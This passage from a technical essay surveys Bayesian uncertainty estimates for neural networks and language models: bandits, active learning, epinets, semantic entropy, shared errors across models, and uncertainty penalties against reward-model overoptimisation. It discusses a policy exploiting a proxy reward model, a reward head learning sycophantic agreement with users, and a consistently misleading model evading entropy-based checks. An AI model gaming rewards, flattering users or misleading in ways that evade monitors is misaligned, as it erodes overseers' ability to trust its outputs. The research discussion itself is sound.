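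The best variant by far also treated the noise variance as uncertain, as Riquelme and colleagues' learner does. The labels then affect the reported uncertainty, because surprising labels raise the estimated noise and widen the posterior over the weights. However, this variant needed a computationally heavy search for good settings. Without tuning, every two-layer variant became significantly worse on at least one of the ordinary datasets. A bandit learner rarely has data for such a search before it starts. Ober and Rasmussen conclude that exact inference over some of the weights can beat approximate inference over all of them, which agrees with the bandit results.

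### Better last layers on the wheel

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used the wheel to test Rich-BLL, their last-layer Bayesian method, whose prior reflects the earlier layers' gradients. The table again gives regret relative to random choice.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | 1.20 | 5.30 | 12.10 | 55.80 | Own runs |
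| Neural-linear | 1.10 | 4.32 | 11.42 | 52.64 | Borrowed |
| VBLL | 0.46 | 2.54 | 4.82 | 24.44 | Borrowed |
| Rich-BLL | 0.48 | 2.60 | 4.70 | 21.80 | Own runs |

VBLL closes 98% of the gap between the plain last layer and Rich-BLL at δ = 0.95 and 92% at δ = 0.99. VBLL is a last-layer method with no distribution over the earlier weights, so a learner can explore the wheel well without one. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, however, read the gap as confirmation that uncertainty beyond the last layer improves exploration. The remaining difference between Rich-BLL and VBLL at δ = 0.99 is 2.6, about 1.5 times its standard error, which is only weak evidence that Rich-BLL explores better.

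Rich-BLL's wider prior is another possible explanation, because Thompson sampling depends directly on the size of the variance. A plain last layer with a tuned prior scale would test this, but the comparison does not include one.

The borrowed rows come from Harrison and colleagues, and the neural-linear figures match those Riquelme and colleagues published in 2018. The experiments differ in several ways, such as that Riquelme and colleagues' network has one output per action, while Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' network takes the action as an input. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little. But the plain last layer and the older neural-linear model score similarly at every difficulty, so the much larger gap between them and VBLL is probably real.

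### Disagreement and shared unknowns

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples to label. The best-known Bayesian version is *BALD*, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement:

1. Label a few random examples and fit the model and its posterior.
2. Draw several settings of the weights, and use each to predict the labels of the unlabelled examples.
3. Score each example by the mutual information between its label and the weights.
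4. Label the examples with the highest scores, add them to the training set and repeat.

BALD avoids examples whose labels are as random as a fair coin toss, but it scores each example separately, so it can waste labels on several that depend on the same unknown.

Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that each of two contracts is enforceable. Both answers may depend on whether a court upheld the same law, or they may depend on separate rulings about two unrelated laws.

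| Answers | One shared unknown | Two separate unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

One label settles both questions if they depend on the same unknown, but the learner needs two labels if they depend on separate unknowns. If each setting of the weights is certain of its answers, each question has a mutual information of 1 bit in both cases, so BALD cannot distinguish them.

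A last-layer posterior does represent such correlations. In regression, the covariance between the predictions at x and x′ is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x′), and labelling x reduces the variance at x′ by

(φ(x)ᵀSφ(x′))² / (φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) + σ²)

If a model's predictions at two inputs each have variance 1 and the noise variance σ² is 0.1, labeling one input reduces the variance at the other to about 0.09 when the predictions are perfectly correlated, and leaves it at 1 when they are uncorrelated.

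Feature collapse distorts these correlations as well as the variances. In the three-weight network, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same feature, so the last-layer posterior gives their predictions a correlation of 1. Under the full linearised posterior, the correlation is 0.02. A learner that relied on the last layer would treat more labels at (1, 0) as a full substitute for a label at (1, 5), and might never select (1, 5) for labelling.

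Correlations between weights also affect Thompson sampling. In a linear simulation with 20 actions, Riquelme and colleagues tried two approximations without these correlations. One kept the exact variance of each weight and did very badly with 30 input variables, because drawing weights independently often produced models that the data had already ruled out. The other, the mean-field solution, has smaller variances and did better than the exact posterior. Dropping correlations can therefore be less harmful if the variances shrink to compensate.

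### Epistemic neural networks

A *joint prediction* gives a probability to every combination of answers, as the contract table does. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that researchers should judge uncertainty by the NLL of joint predictions. They prove that a model with a low expected NLL on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, but that a low expected NLL on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions when the reward depends on the action and the labels being predicted. For example, if the learner has to bet on whether the two contracts have the same answer, the separate probabilities of 50% don't help, but the joint probabilities show that the bet is safe when the unknown is shared.

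Their method adds a small network, the *epinet*, to an existing one. The combined output is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z)

where μ is the original network and z is a random Gaussian vector. Using the same z for several inputs makes their predictions vary together. The function σ_P is a fixed random network that provides disagreement before training. Training adjusts σ_L to offset σ_P where there are data, and the disagreement that remains elsewhere represents epistemic uncertainty. Bobby He and colleagues' modified ensembles also used fixed random functions in this way. An epinet needs only one pass through the original network, however many values of z the user samples. In a linear version with suitable noise added to the training labels, the predictions approach those of exact Bayesian linear regression as z gains more dimensions.

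On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues froze a trained ResNet and attached an epinet that reads its final features. The combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Accuracy and the NLL of single predictions hardly changed. With randomly chosen inputs, methods may differ only when each joint prediction covers a very large number of them, so the researchers used a special sampling scheme. The size of the improvement depends partly on that scheme.

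The fixed random part of this epinet also includes small convolutional networks that take the image itself as input, so the epinet can give different uncertainty to two images with identical final features. The result is therefore weak evidence about heads that use only those features.

Later work supports the emphasis on joint predictions. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the ImageNet epinet still made much better joint predictions than a ResNet and ensembles when the images changed. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compared tuned methods on artificial problems generated by random networks. Most were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary network on single predictions but differed on joint predictions for ten inputs. The quality of these joint predictions correlated strongly with performance in decision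 problems. ECE and the usual NLL and AUROC score inputs one at a time, so methods that tie on them may still differ in how well they guide a series of choices.

### Language models that choose their training examples

Samplawski and colleagues tested active learning with an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL on SymbolicRegressionQA, the task of matching formulas to graphs. They started with ten labelled examples. In each round, they trained a new adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 random unlabelled examples and labelled the ten with the highest scores. They used BALD scores for the Bayesian methods, while for ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling they used the entropy of the predictions.

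All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the others. ScalaBL did especially well, and deep ensembles and TFB also did well, but BLoB was only about as good as dropout. This nearly reverses the ranking from ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of the same dataset, where ScalaBL had the highest NLL and Laplace-LoRA was among the lowest. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimates the curvature poorly from so few examples, and that ScalaBL's small number of random directions helps by regularising the model.

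The test shows that Bayesian adapters can help when labels are scarce, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing better examples. With small training sets, these methods often have a lower NLL than ordinary LoRA even when all are trained on the same data. Training an ordinary LoRA adapter on each method's selected examples would separate the effect of selection from the effect of Bayesian training. BALD also scored the ten examples in each round individually, so several labels in a round may have resolved the same uncertainty.

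A last-layer posterior, which the benchmark left out, would take much less computation to score unlabelled examples. Samplawski and colleagues found that this scoring was the main bottleneck, so they scored only 1,000 examples per round. With a fixed backbone, the developer can compute the features of every example once. For a head with 4,096 features and one output, each variance φᵀSφ then takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with at least 80 billion for ten passes through an 8-billion-weight model. Adding a labelled example to a regression posterior takes similarly little computation. The saving disappears if the backbone has to change as labels arrive, because the developer must then recompute all the features.

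Whether a fixed backbone is good enough depends on what it has already learned. In *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* (2024), Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues used language models to choose which molecules to test next. They tried both a Bayesian model on top of fixed features and fine-tuned adapters with a posterior. The language models helped the search only if their pretraining or fine-tuning had included chemistry data.

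## Errors that uncertainty about weights does not reveal

A learner that picks its own examples can correct an error only where its posterior is still wide. Some errors leave a last-layer posterior narrow but a posterior over earlier weights wide, as when the features omit a distinction between inputs. Other errors leave every posterior over weights narrow, and in language models these come mainly from falsehoods in the training data, faults in the pretrained weights, scores that measure tokens instead of claims, and training that teaches the wrong objective.

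### False data and wrong model classes

Suppose that 90% of the texts on a yes/no question answer "yes", but the correct answer is "no". A simple Bayesian model starts with a uniform prior on the share of texts that say "yes". After ten texts, nine of them wrong, its estimate of that share is 83%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After 1,000 texts, it is 90%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. More data of the same kind make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

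Last-layer, adapter-level and full-network posteriors all treat the labels as evidence about the truth. In regression with a fixed noise variance, false labels shrink the covariance exactly as much as true ones. If 90% of texts repeat a falsehood and 10% contradict it, about 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty remain. If every text repeats the falsehood, that uncertainty disappears too.

The model in this example accurately describes false texts. *Misspecification* is a different problem, in which no setting of the weights matches the process that produced the data. The posterior then typically concentrates on the setting with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *Posterior contraction under misspecification and heteroscedasticity in non-linear inverse problems* (2026) credits this result to Berk (1966) and to Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012). Misspecification alone is therefore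 no reason to expect a broad posterior, as *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) notes for a network with a Bayesian output layer.

Freezing the backbone can itself cause misspecification. Suppose the frozen backbone gives two kinds of document the same single feature, 1, although the right outputs are 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second. With 10,000 training examples, 90% of them of the first kind, and prior and noise variances of 1, a last-layer regression predicts 0.8 for both. Its epistemic standard deviation is 0.01, so its error of 1.8 on the second kind is 180 standard deviations. The noise term widens the error bars equally for both kinds.

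A more flexible model is less likely to be misspecified, but *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) points out that many settings of a flexible network may fit the training data perfectly, and that the full Bayesian prediction may still be poorly calibrated. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) adds that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

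### Errors in the pretrained weights

An adapter-level posterior treats the pretrained weights as exact. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) is an unusually clear example because it never trains the adapters. It attaches LoRA matrices to a released model, sets B to zero and uses data only to estimate curvature, so the posterior is centred on the released model, including its mistakes. With B at zero, a small change in A has no effect on the output, so the curvature for A is zero and the uncertainty about A comes entirely from the prior.

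Suppose the pretrained model prefers a false answer by a logit of 3, which is 95% confidence, and the fine-tuning data are irrelevant to the question. The adapters add uncertainty with mean zero and variance v to this logit. Under the probit formula, confidence falls to 93% if v is 1 and to 87% if v is 4, but the model still prefers the false answer. A true answer with the same logit and gradient would get the same confidence. The added uncertainty depends on how sensitive the output is to the adapters, and it doesn't measure how well the pretraining corpus supported the answer.

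A last-layer posterior fitted to the fine-tuning data has the same limitation. A full-network posterior lets the faulty weights vary, but if the developer fits it only to the fine-tuning data, its variance on an unrelated fact is mostly the prior variance. A posterior computed from the pretraining corpus could be wide for facts the corpus rarely mentions, but it would still be narrow for falsehoods the corpus often repeats.

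A model's error may not come from missing data. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested language models on trivia questions that each model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They changed the prompt slightly, for instance by adding an instruction to be truthful. The models then got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt.

To check that the weights still contained the right answers, Simhi and colleagues shifted the activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On one dataset, this fixed 13% to 21% of the errors, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. More training examples of the same facts might do little for the first kind of error, so it fits poorly with the idea that epistemic uncertainty is a shortage of data.

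### Tokens and claims

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a reader wants to know whether a claim is true. Suppose the only important fact in a 100-token answer is a date, which depends on one token. The model gives that token a probability of 50% and each of the others 99%. Jiang and Park measure confidence in a whole output by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is 98.3% here. It would be 99% if the date were as certain as the rest, so the uncertainty about the date lowers the score by less than one percentage point. Multiplying the probabilities shows the difference more clearly, giving 18% instead of 37%, but the product is also lower for longer answers. Jiang and Park acknowledge that good calibration by their measure does not show that each sentence is correct.

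Differences in wording cause the opposite problem, because a model can be unsure how to phrase an answer and sure of its meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from the same model. They used ten.
2. Use a language model to judge whether one answer implies another, given the question, and group together answers that imply each other.
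3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or count the answers if the probabilities are unavailable.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, the *semantic entropy*.

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and always answers Paris, but uses four different wordings, which appear four, three, two and one times. The entropy over wordings is 1.85 bits, while the semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is zero. If ten answers about a drug's target split evenly between two proteins, and each protein is always named in the same words, both entropies are 1 bit. Entropy over wordings therefore ranks the question about France as more uncertain than the one about the drug, and semantic entropy corrects the order.

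Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Farquhar and colleagues also applied it to biographies written by GPT-4. They split the text into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

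Semantic entropy is computed from samples drawn with one setting of the weights, so it needs no posterior, but it does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that mutual information could replace entropy. One could draw several settings of the weights, sample answers from each, group all the answers by meaning, and compute the mutual information between the meaning and the weights. Any posterior over the weights would work, including a last-layer one. However, the last-layer approach would lose most of its speed advantage, because different sampled heads generate different texts and the backbone has to process each of them.

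*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested weight uncertainty on long answers by adding low-rank noise to a model's attention weights, computing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at every token, and summing each over the answer. On competition maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the epistemic sum separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.829, and the aleatoric sum with 0.824, so disagreement between weight settings hardly improved on ordinary token uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which was designed mainly for short answers, reached only 0.629.

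Selecting responses by the epistemic sum gave lower precision than no selection on a test of factual accuracy with a smaller model. Zhang and colleagues kept the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the precision of the claims in those responses. Precision was 52.4% without selection, 61.5% with the aleatoric sum and 45.3% with the epistemic sum. They chose the strength of the noise rather than fitting it to training data, so a fitted posterior might do better.

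The type of question can also make these scores misleading. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with many acceptable answers get high uncertainty scores even when the model answers them well. Ambiguous questions get lower scores than questions the model answers incorrectly, because the model picks one interpretation and answers that.

### The same wrong answer every time

If all ten samples make the same false claim, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and they exclude errors that a model has learned from bad data. They also argue that arbitrary errors must be common, since the method did well at predicting mistakes of all kinds. Later evidence suggests that how common they are depends on the model and the questions.

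Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants had sampled from OpenAI models, 50 for each question and prompt. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in only 62% of cases, but its majority answer was wrong in 36% of them, so the more consistent model was wrong more often when its answers agreed. Part of the agreement came from a bias towards certain option positions. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not prompted to reason step by step, so the 48% may not apply to current models. In a separate comparison, prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%.

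Simhi and colleagues found that models made high-certainty errors even on questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six. These made up 9% to 43% of the new errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, they made up 23% of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B's errors on one dataset and 31% on the other.

On the second dataset, that model's high-certainty errors under two prompt styles overlapped by 25%, compared with 10% for random sets of errors of the same size, so these errors were more than noise around a threshold. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general. A linear classifier trained on activations to recognise errors did better, so the activations contained some evidence of the mistakes that the model's confidence did not reflect. A developer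 needs labelled errors to use that evidence, and a posterior over the existing output weights does not supply them.

### Mistakes that different models share

Comparing separate models can expose errors that repeated sampling from one model misses. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On multiple-choice exam questions, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by self-consistency, disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

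Comparing a model's answers with a second model's does not reveal mistakes that both make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% of the time on the other. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%, respectively. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two models that were both right would then be counted as making the same error.

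Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of similar errors from that of frequent ones. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose each of two checkers accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

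Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one type of linear probe. Like a last layer, a linear probe is a linear map on a model's activations. Among 15 models with up to 405 billion weights, choosing a checker from another family reduced the rate at which both models accepted false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25), so reading the activations did not make the two checks more independent. Fitting the probes to the same kinds of labelled claims may have contributed to the correlation.

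Contradictory answers can give a lower bound on the errors two models share, without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each false statement with its opposite, such as "61 is greater than 72" and "61 is less than 72", so exactly one is true. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. Of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers, at most 37% were false, and contradictions of this kind showed that at least 11% were false. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

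Voting across models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of collective knowledge, since at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

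*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This correlation is hard to interpret as a shared mistake, because if an error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, two forecasters who both gave the true probabilities would also have perfectly correlated errors.

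Members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data, so they will usually agree on a falsehood in those data. They can also agree when the data leave the answer open. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that pass information along the links of a graph, such as a road map. In a test on predicting traffic speeds, an ensemble of five had an NLL of 2.39, only slightly better than a single network's 2.51 and much worse than the 1.37 of a constant prediction that ignored the road. A variational posterior over the weights scored 1.32, so the failure was specific to the ensemble.

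In Vieira and colleagues' main classification tests, ensembles raised the likelihood of the right labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. They link the excessive agreement between ensemble members to the way these networks average over neighbouring points. The result may therefore not carry over to language models, but it shows that training networks separately does not guarantee that they will disagree in useful ways.

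### A wrong objective

Training can leave a model's objective undetermined or teach the wrong one. Suppose a linear head scores answers using two features, each equal to 1 or −1: whether the answer is correct, and whether the user already believes it. All 100 training examples are correct answers that the user believes, with a target score of 1. With prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior variance of the score is 0.01 for such answers but 2 for correct answers that the user disbelieves. The head has learned to give high scores to answers with both properties, and its uncertainty is high when an answer has only one.

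If ten examples are added in which human raters scored correct answers −1 when users disbelieved them, the head predicts −0.95 for such answers, and the variance falls from 2 to 0.095. The head has learned to favour agreement with the user, and more ratings of this kind would reduce the variance further. Extending the posterior to the adapters or the whole network would not help, because all the evidence supports the unwanted objective.

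A model that has learned to mislead consistently also produces samples that agree, so its semantic entropy is low. Farquhar and colleagues exclude models whose training objectives systematically produce dangerous behaviour, and none of the experiments above tests such a model. A second model might give different answers, but not if its training rewarded the same behaviour.

### The purpose of a weight posterior

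Defenders of these methods can reply that a weight posterior is not meant to detect a wrong model class. Bayesian inference takes a model and a dataset as given and derives what they imply about the weights. On this view, when the posterior is narrow around weights that give false answers, the calculation is correct but the data or the model is flawed, and the remedy is better data or a better model.

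That is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not cover everything that developers promise. Zhang and colleagues present TokUR as a way for language models to assess and improve their own responses and become more reliable. Jiang and Park are more careful, stating that calibration does not eliminate hallucinations, but they also say that it makes uncertainty "actionable", so that a user can decide whether to trust an answer, check it or pass it to someone else. These decisions depend on the total chance of error, including errors unrelated to uncertainty about the weights.

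Calibration on labelled answers can account for some of these errors on average. If 10% of a model's most confident answers are consistently wrong, recalibration can assign 90% confidence to every answer in that group. The user then knows the group's error rate but not which answers are wrong. If the labels contain the same misconception as the model, the error rate is also wrong, because false answers count as correct.

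In the table, an asterisk marks an entry inferred from how the method works. Entries without an asterisk are based on measurements, and a dash means that neither inference nor measurement gives a clear answer. The adapter-level entry for long answers comes from TokUR, whose low-rank noise only resembles an adapter-level posterior.

| Failure | Last-layer posterior | Adapter-level posterior | Full-network posterior | Semantic entropy | Second model |
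|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features omit a relevant distinction | Missed* | Sometimes flagged* | Sometimes flagged* | Missed* | Sometimes flagged* |
| Training data repeat a falsehood | Missed* | Missed* | Missed* | Missed* | Missed if its data repeat it too* |
| Pretrained weights are wrong about a rare fact | Missed* | Missed* | Flagged if fitted to the pretraining data* | Sometimes flagged* | Sometimes flagged* |
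| Long answer contains a false claim | Diluted by other tokens* | Flagged in maths, missed in factual text | Diluted by other tokens* | Often flagged in biographies, less often in maths | Sometimes flagged* |
| Model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample | – | – | – | Missed | Sometimes flagged |
| Training teaches the wrong objective | Missed* | Missed* | Missed* | Missed* | Missed if trained the same way* |

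## Uncertainty scores in reward models and monitors

A posterior that misses some errors can still be useful if it flags others early enough for someone to act. Two forms of AI oversight rely on this. A developer training a language model can lower the reward for responses whose reward scores are uncertain, and the operator of a monitor can send doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. Both uses require scoring a very large number of texts, so it helps that a last-layer posterior needs little compute.

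### Overoptimisation

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, using the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that people prefer y to y′ is sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). The language model being trained, called the *policy*, then learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(policy, starting model)

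where the second term penalises moving away from the starting model. A simpler option is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

*Overoptimisation* occurs when further optimisation raises the reward model's score but lowers the true quality of the responses. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. After long training against a small reward model, a policy was asked for a company that gives back to the community and answered with repeated variations on "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The small model scored this response 7.1, while a larger one scored it −0.9.

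Optimisation makes errors matter more because it selects for them. If 100 responses are equally good and their scoring errors are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring response is overrated by 2.5 on average.

Most experiments use a design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. It labels the comparisons used to train a smaller "proxy" reward model, then grades the responses that the proxy scores highly. This makes true quality easy to measure, but because the same model provides both the labels and the grades, the design leaves out any misconception that human raters share.

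### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The usual remedy replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − k u(x, y)

where u is the variance or standard deviation of the reward and k sets the degree of caution. If u is the same for every response to a prompt, the penalty does not change which response is best.

The penalty does not follow from the posterior alone. If the aim is to maximise expected reward, only the posterior mean matters. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it by adding an imaginary adversary, who replaces the posterior over rewards with a worse distribution and pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The policy then faces an effective reward of

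−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward equals μ − σ²/(2β). The penalty disappears as β grows, while as β approaches zero, an ensemble's effective reward becomes the lowest reward given by any of its members. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two values could differ.

With β at 0.05, k is 10, so a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and one of 1 lowers it by 10. The prior scale can therefore determine whether the penalty is negligible or overwhelms the reward. Developers can compensate by tuning k, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned values often offset calibration errors.

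### A penalty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute the uncertainty from the reward model's final features:

u = b √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), with M = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum covers both responses in every training comparison, λ acts as a prior, and b sets the overall size. This is the last-layer standard deviation in different notation.

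They justify it with a theorem about infinitely wide networks, which bounds the error in the reward by u plus a constant that covers the backbone's error. They drop the constant when comparing responses. However, the constant is only a bound, and the backbone's error, which corresponds to the earlier-layer term of the linearised network, can vary from one response to the next. The theorem therefore does not show that u ranks responses by their total error.

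The matrix M also counts information that the comparisons do not contain. Suppose a reward model has two features and 100 training comparisons. The first feature is 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, while the second is 1 for both. With λ = 1, both diagonal entries of M are 201, which implies that the two weights are equally well determined. But the second feature cancels out of every comparison, so the comparisons provide no information about its weight. A posterior built from the differences between the two responses' features leaves that weight at its prior variance.

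Zhang and colleagues tested the score with a gold model of 13 billion weights and a proxy of 7 billion. As training continued and the proxy increasingly overrated the policy's responses, the last-layer uncertainty rose too. It tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards better than disagreement among three reward models of 3 billion weights each, especially on summaries of online posts. But the gap and the uncertainty both grow during training, which may explain part of the correlation, and it is less clear how well the score identifies overrated responses at any one step. On the summaries, the uncertainty from a Gaussian process on the same features rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

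Their training method, *AdvPO*, applies the uncertainty to the policy's average behaviour. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. AdvPO looks for the worst head weights within the confidence region, which changes the reward part of the objective to

gᵀŵ − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where ŵ contains the trained head weights. If two responses deviate from the references in opposite directions, their deviations cancel in g, whereas a separate penalty on each response would lower both rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic than the separate penalties.

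They then trained reward models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies, with human judges deciding where GPT-4's results were inconsistent. The table gives percentages of wins and losses, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty against no penalty | 33.5 | 27.0 | 50 | 30 |
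| Last-layer penalty against penalty from three smaller models | 39.5 | 31.0 | 64 | 26 |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| AdvPO against reference responses without uncertainty | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |

With 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize, the simple penalty's lead over no penalty could be due to chance on dialogue but probably isn't on summaries. AdvPO's 57-point lead on summaries shrinks to 16 points when the other policy also uses reference responses, so much of the gain came from the references. Its advantage in the last row is between 1.6 and 2 standard errors on each dataset, which is moderate evidence that using uncertainty helped. Zhang and colleagues avoided AdvPO checkpoints whose uncertainty kept rising but chose the ordinary policy's checkpoint by validation reward alone, so some of AdvPO's advantage may come from when training stopped.

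### Adapters and ensembles

Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA, their adapter-level method, to a proxy reward model with 70 million weights. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 12,500 responses from a policy with 1.4 billion weights and used best-of-n sampling with different values of n. Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected response eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the adapter-level variance or standard deviation from the proxy's score gave considerably better gold scores at large n. An ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the results further.

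The experiment did not include a last-layer posterior for comparison. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of adapters matched ensembles of whole reward models in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. This result is weak evidence against last-layer posteriors, because separately trained heads on one backbone tend to learn the same function, even in directions where a Gaussian posterior would be wide. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a compromise, training several linear heads together with a shared backbone and taking the lowest reward.

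In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining five reward models: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With correct labels, all three improved the final best-of-n score by up to about 30% over a single model. With 25% of the labels flipped at random, the improvement reached about 75%, and only the mean still led to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final performance.

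Much of the benefit thus came from averaging the ensemble members' rewards, without using their disagreement. A Laplace approximation cannot provide this benefit because it leaves the trained model's mean reward unchanged. It does have the statistical advantage that a last-layer posterior has an exact formula for its variance, although that variance may be the wrong one. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%.

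### Reward models with different pretraining

The five models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much sharing a pretrained network limits an ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data with different seeds, making 25 reward models for each size and task.

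The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation selected. When one reward model chose the best of n responses, models with the same pretraining gave that choice a higher score than models with different pretraining. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining chose different ones more than half the time on both tasks where people had compared responses. The gap persisted in larger models, and reinforcement learning widened the disagreement.

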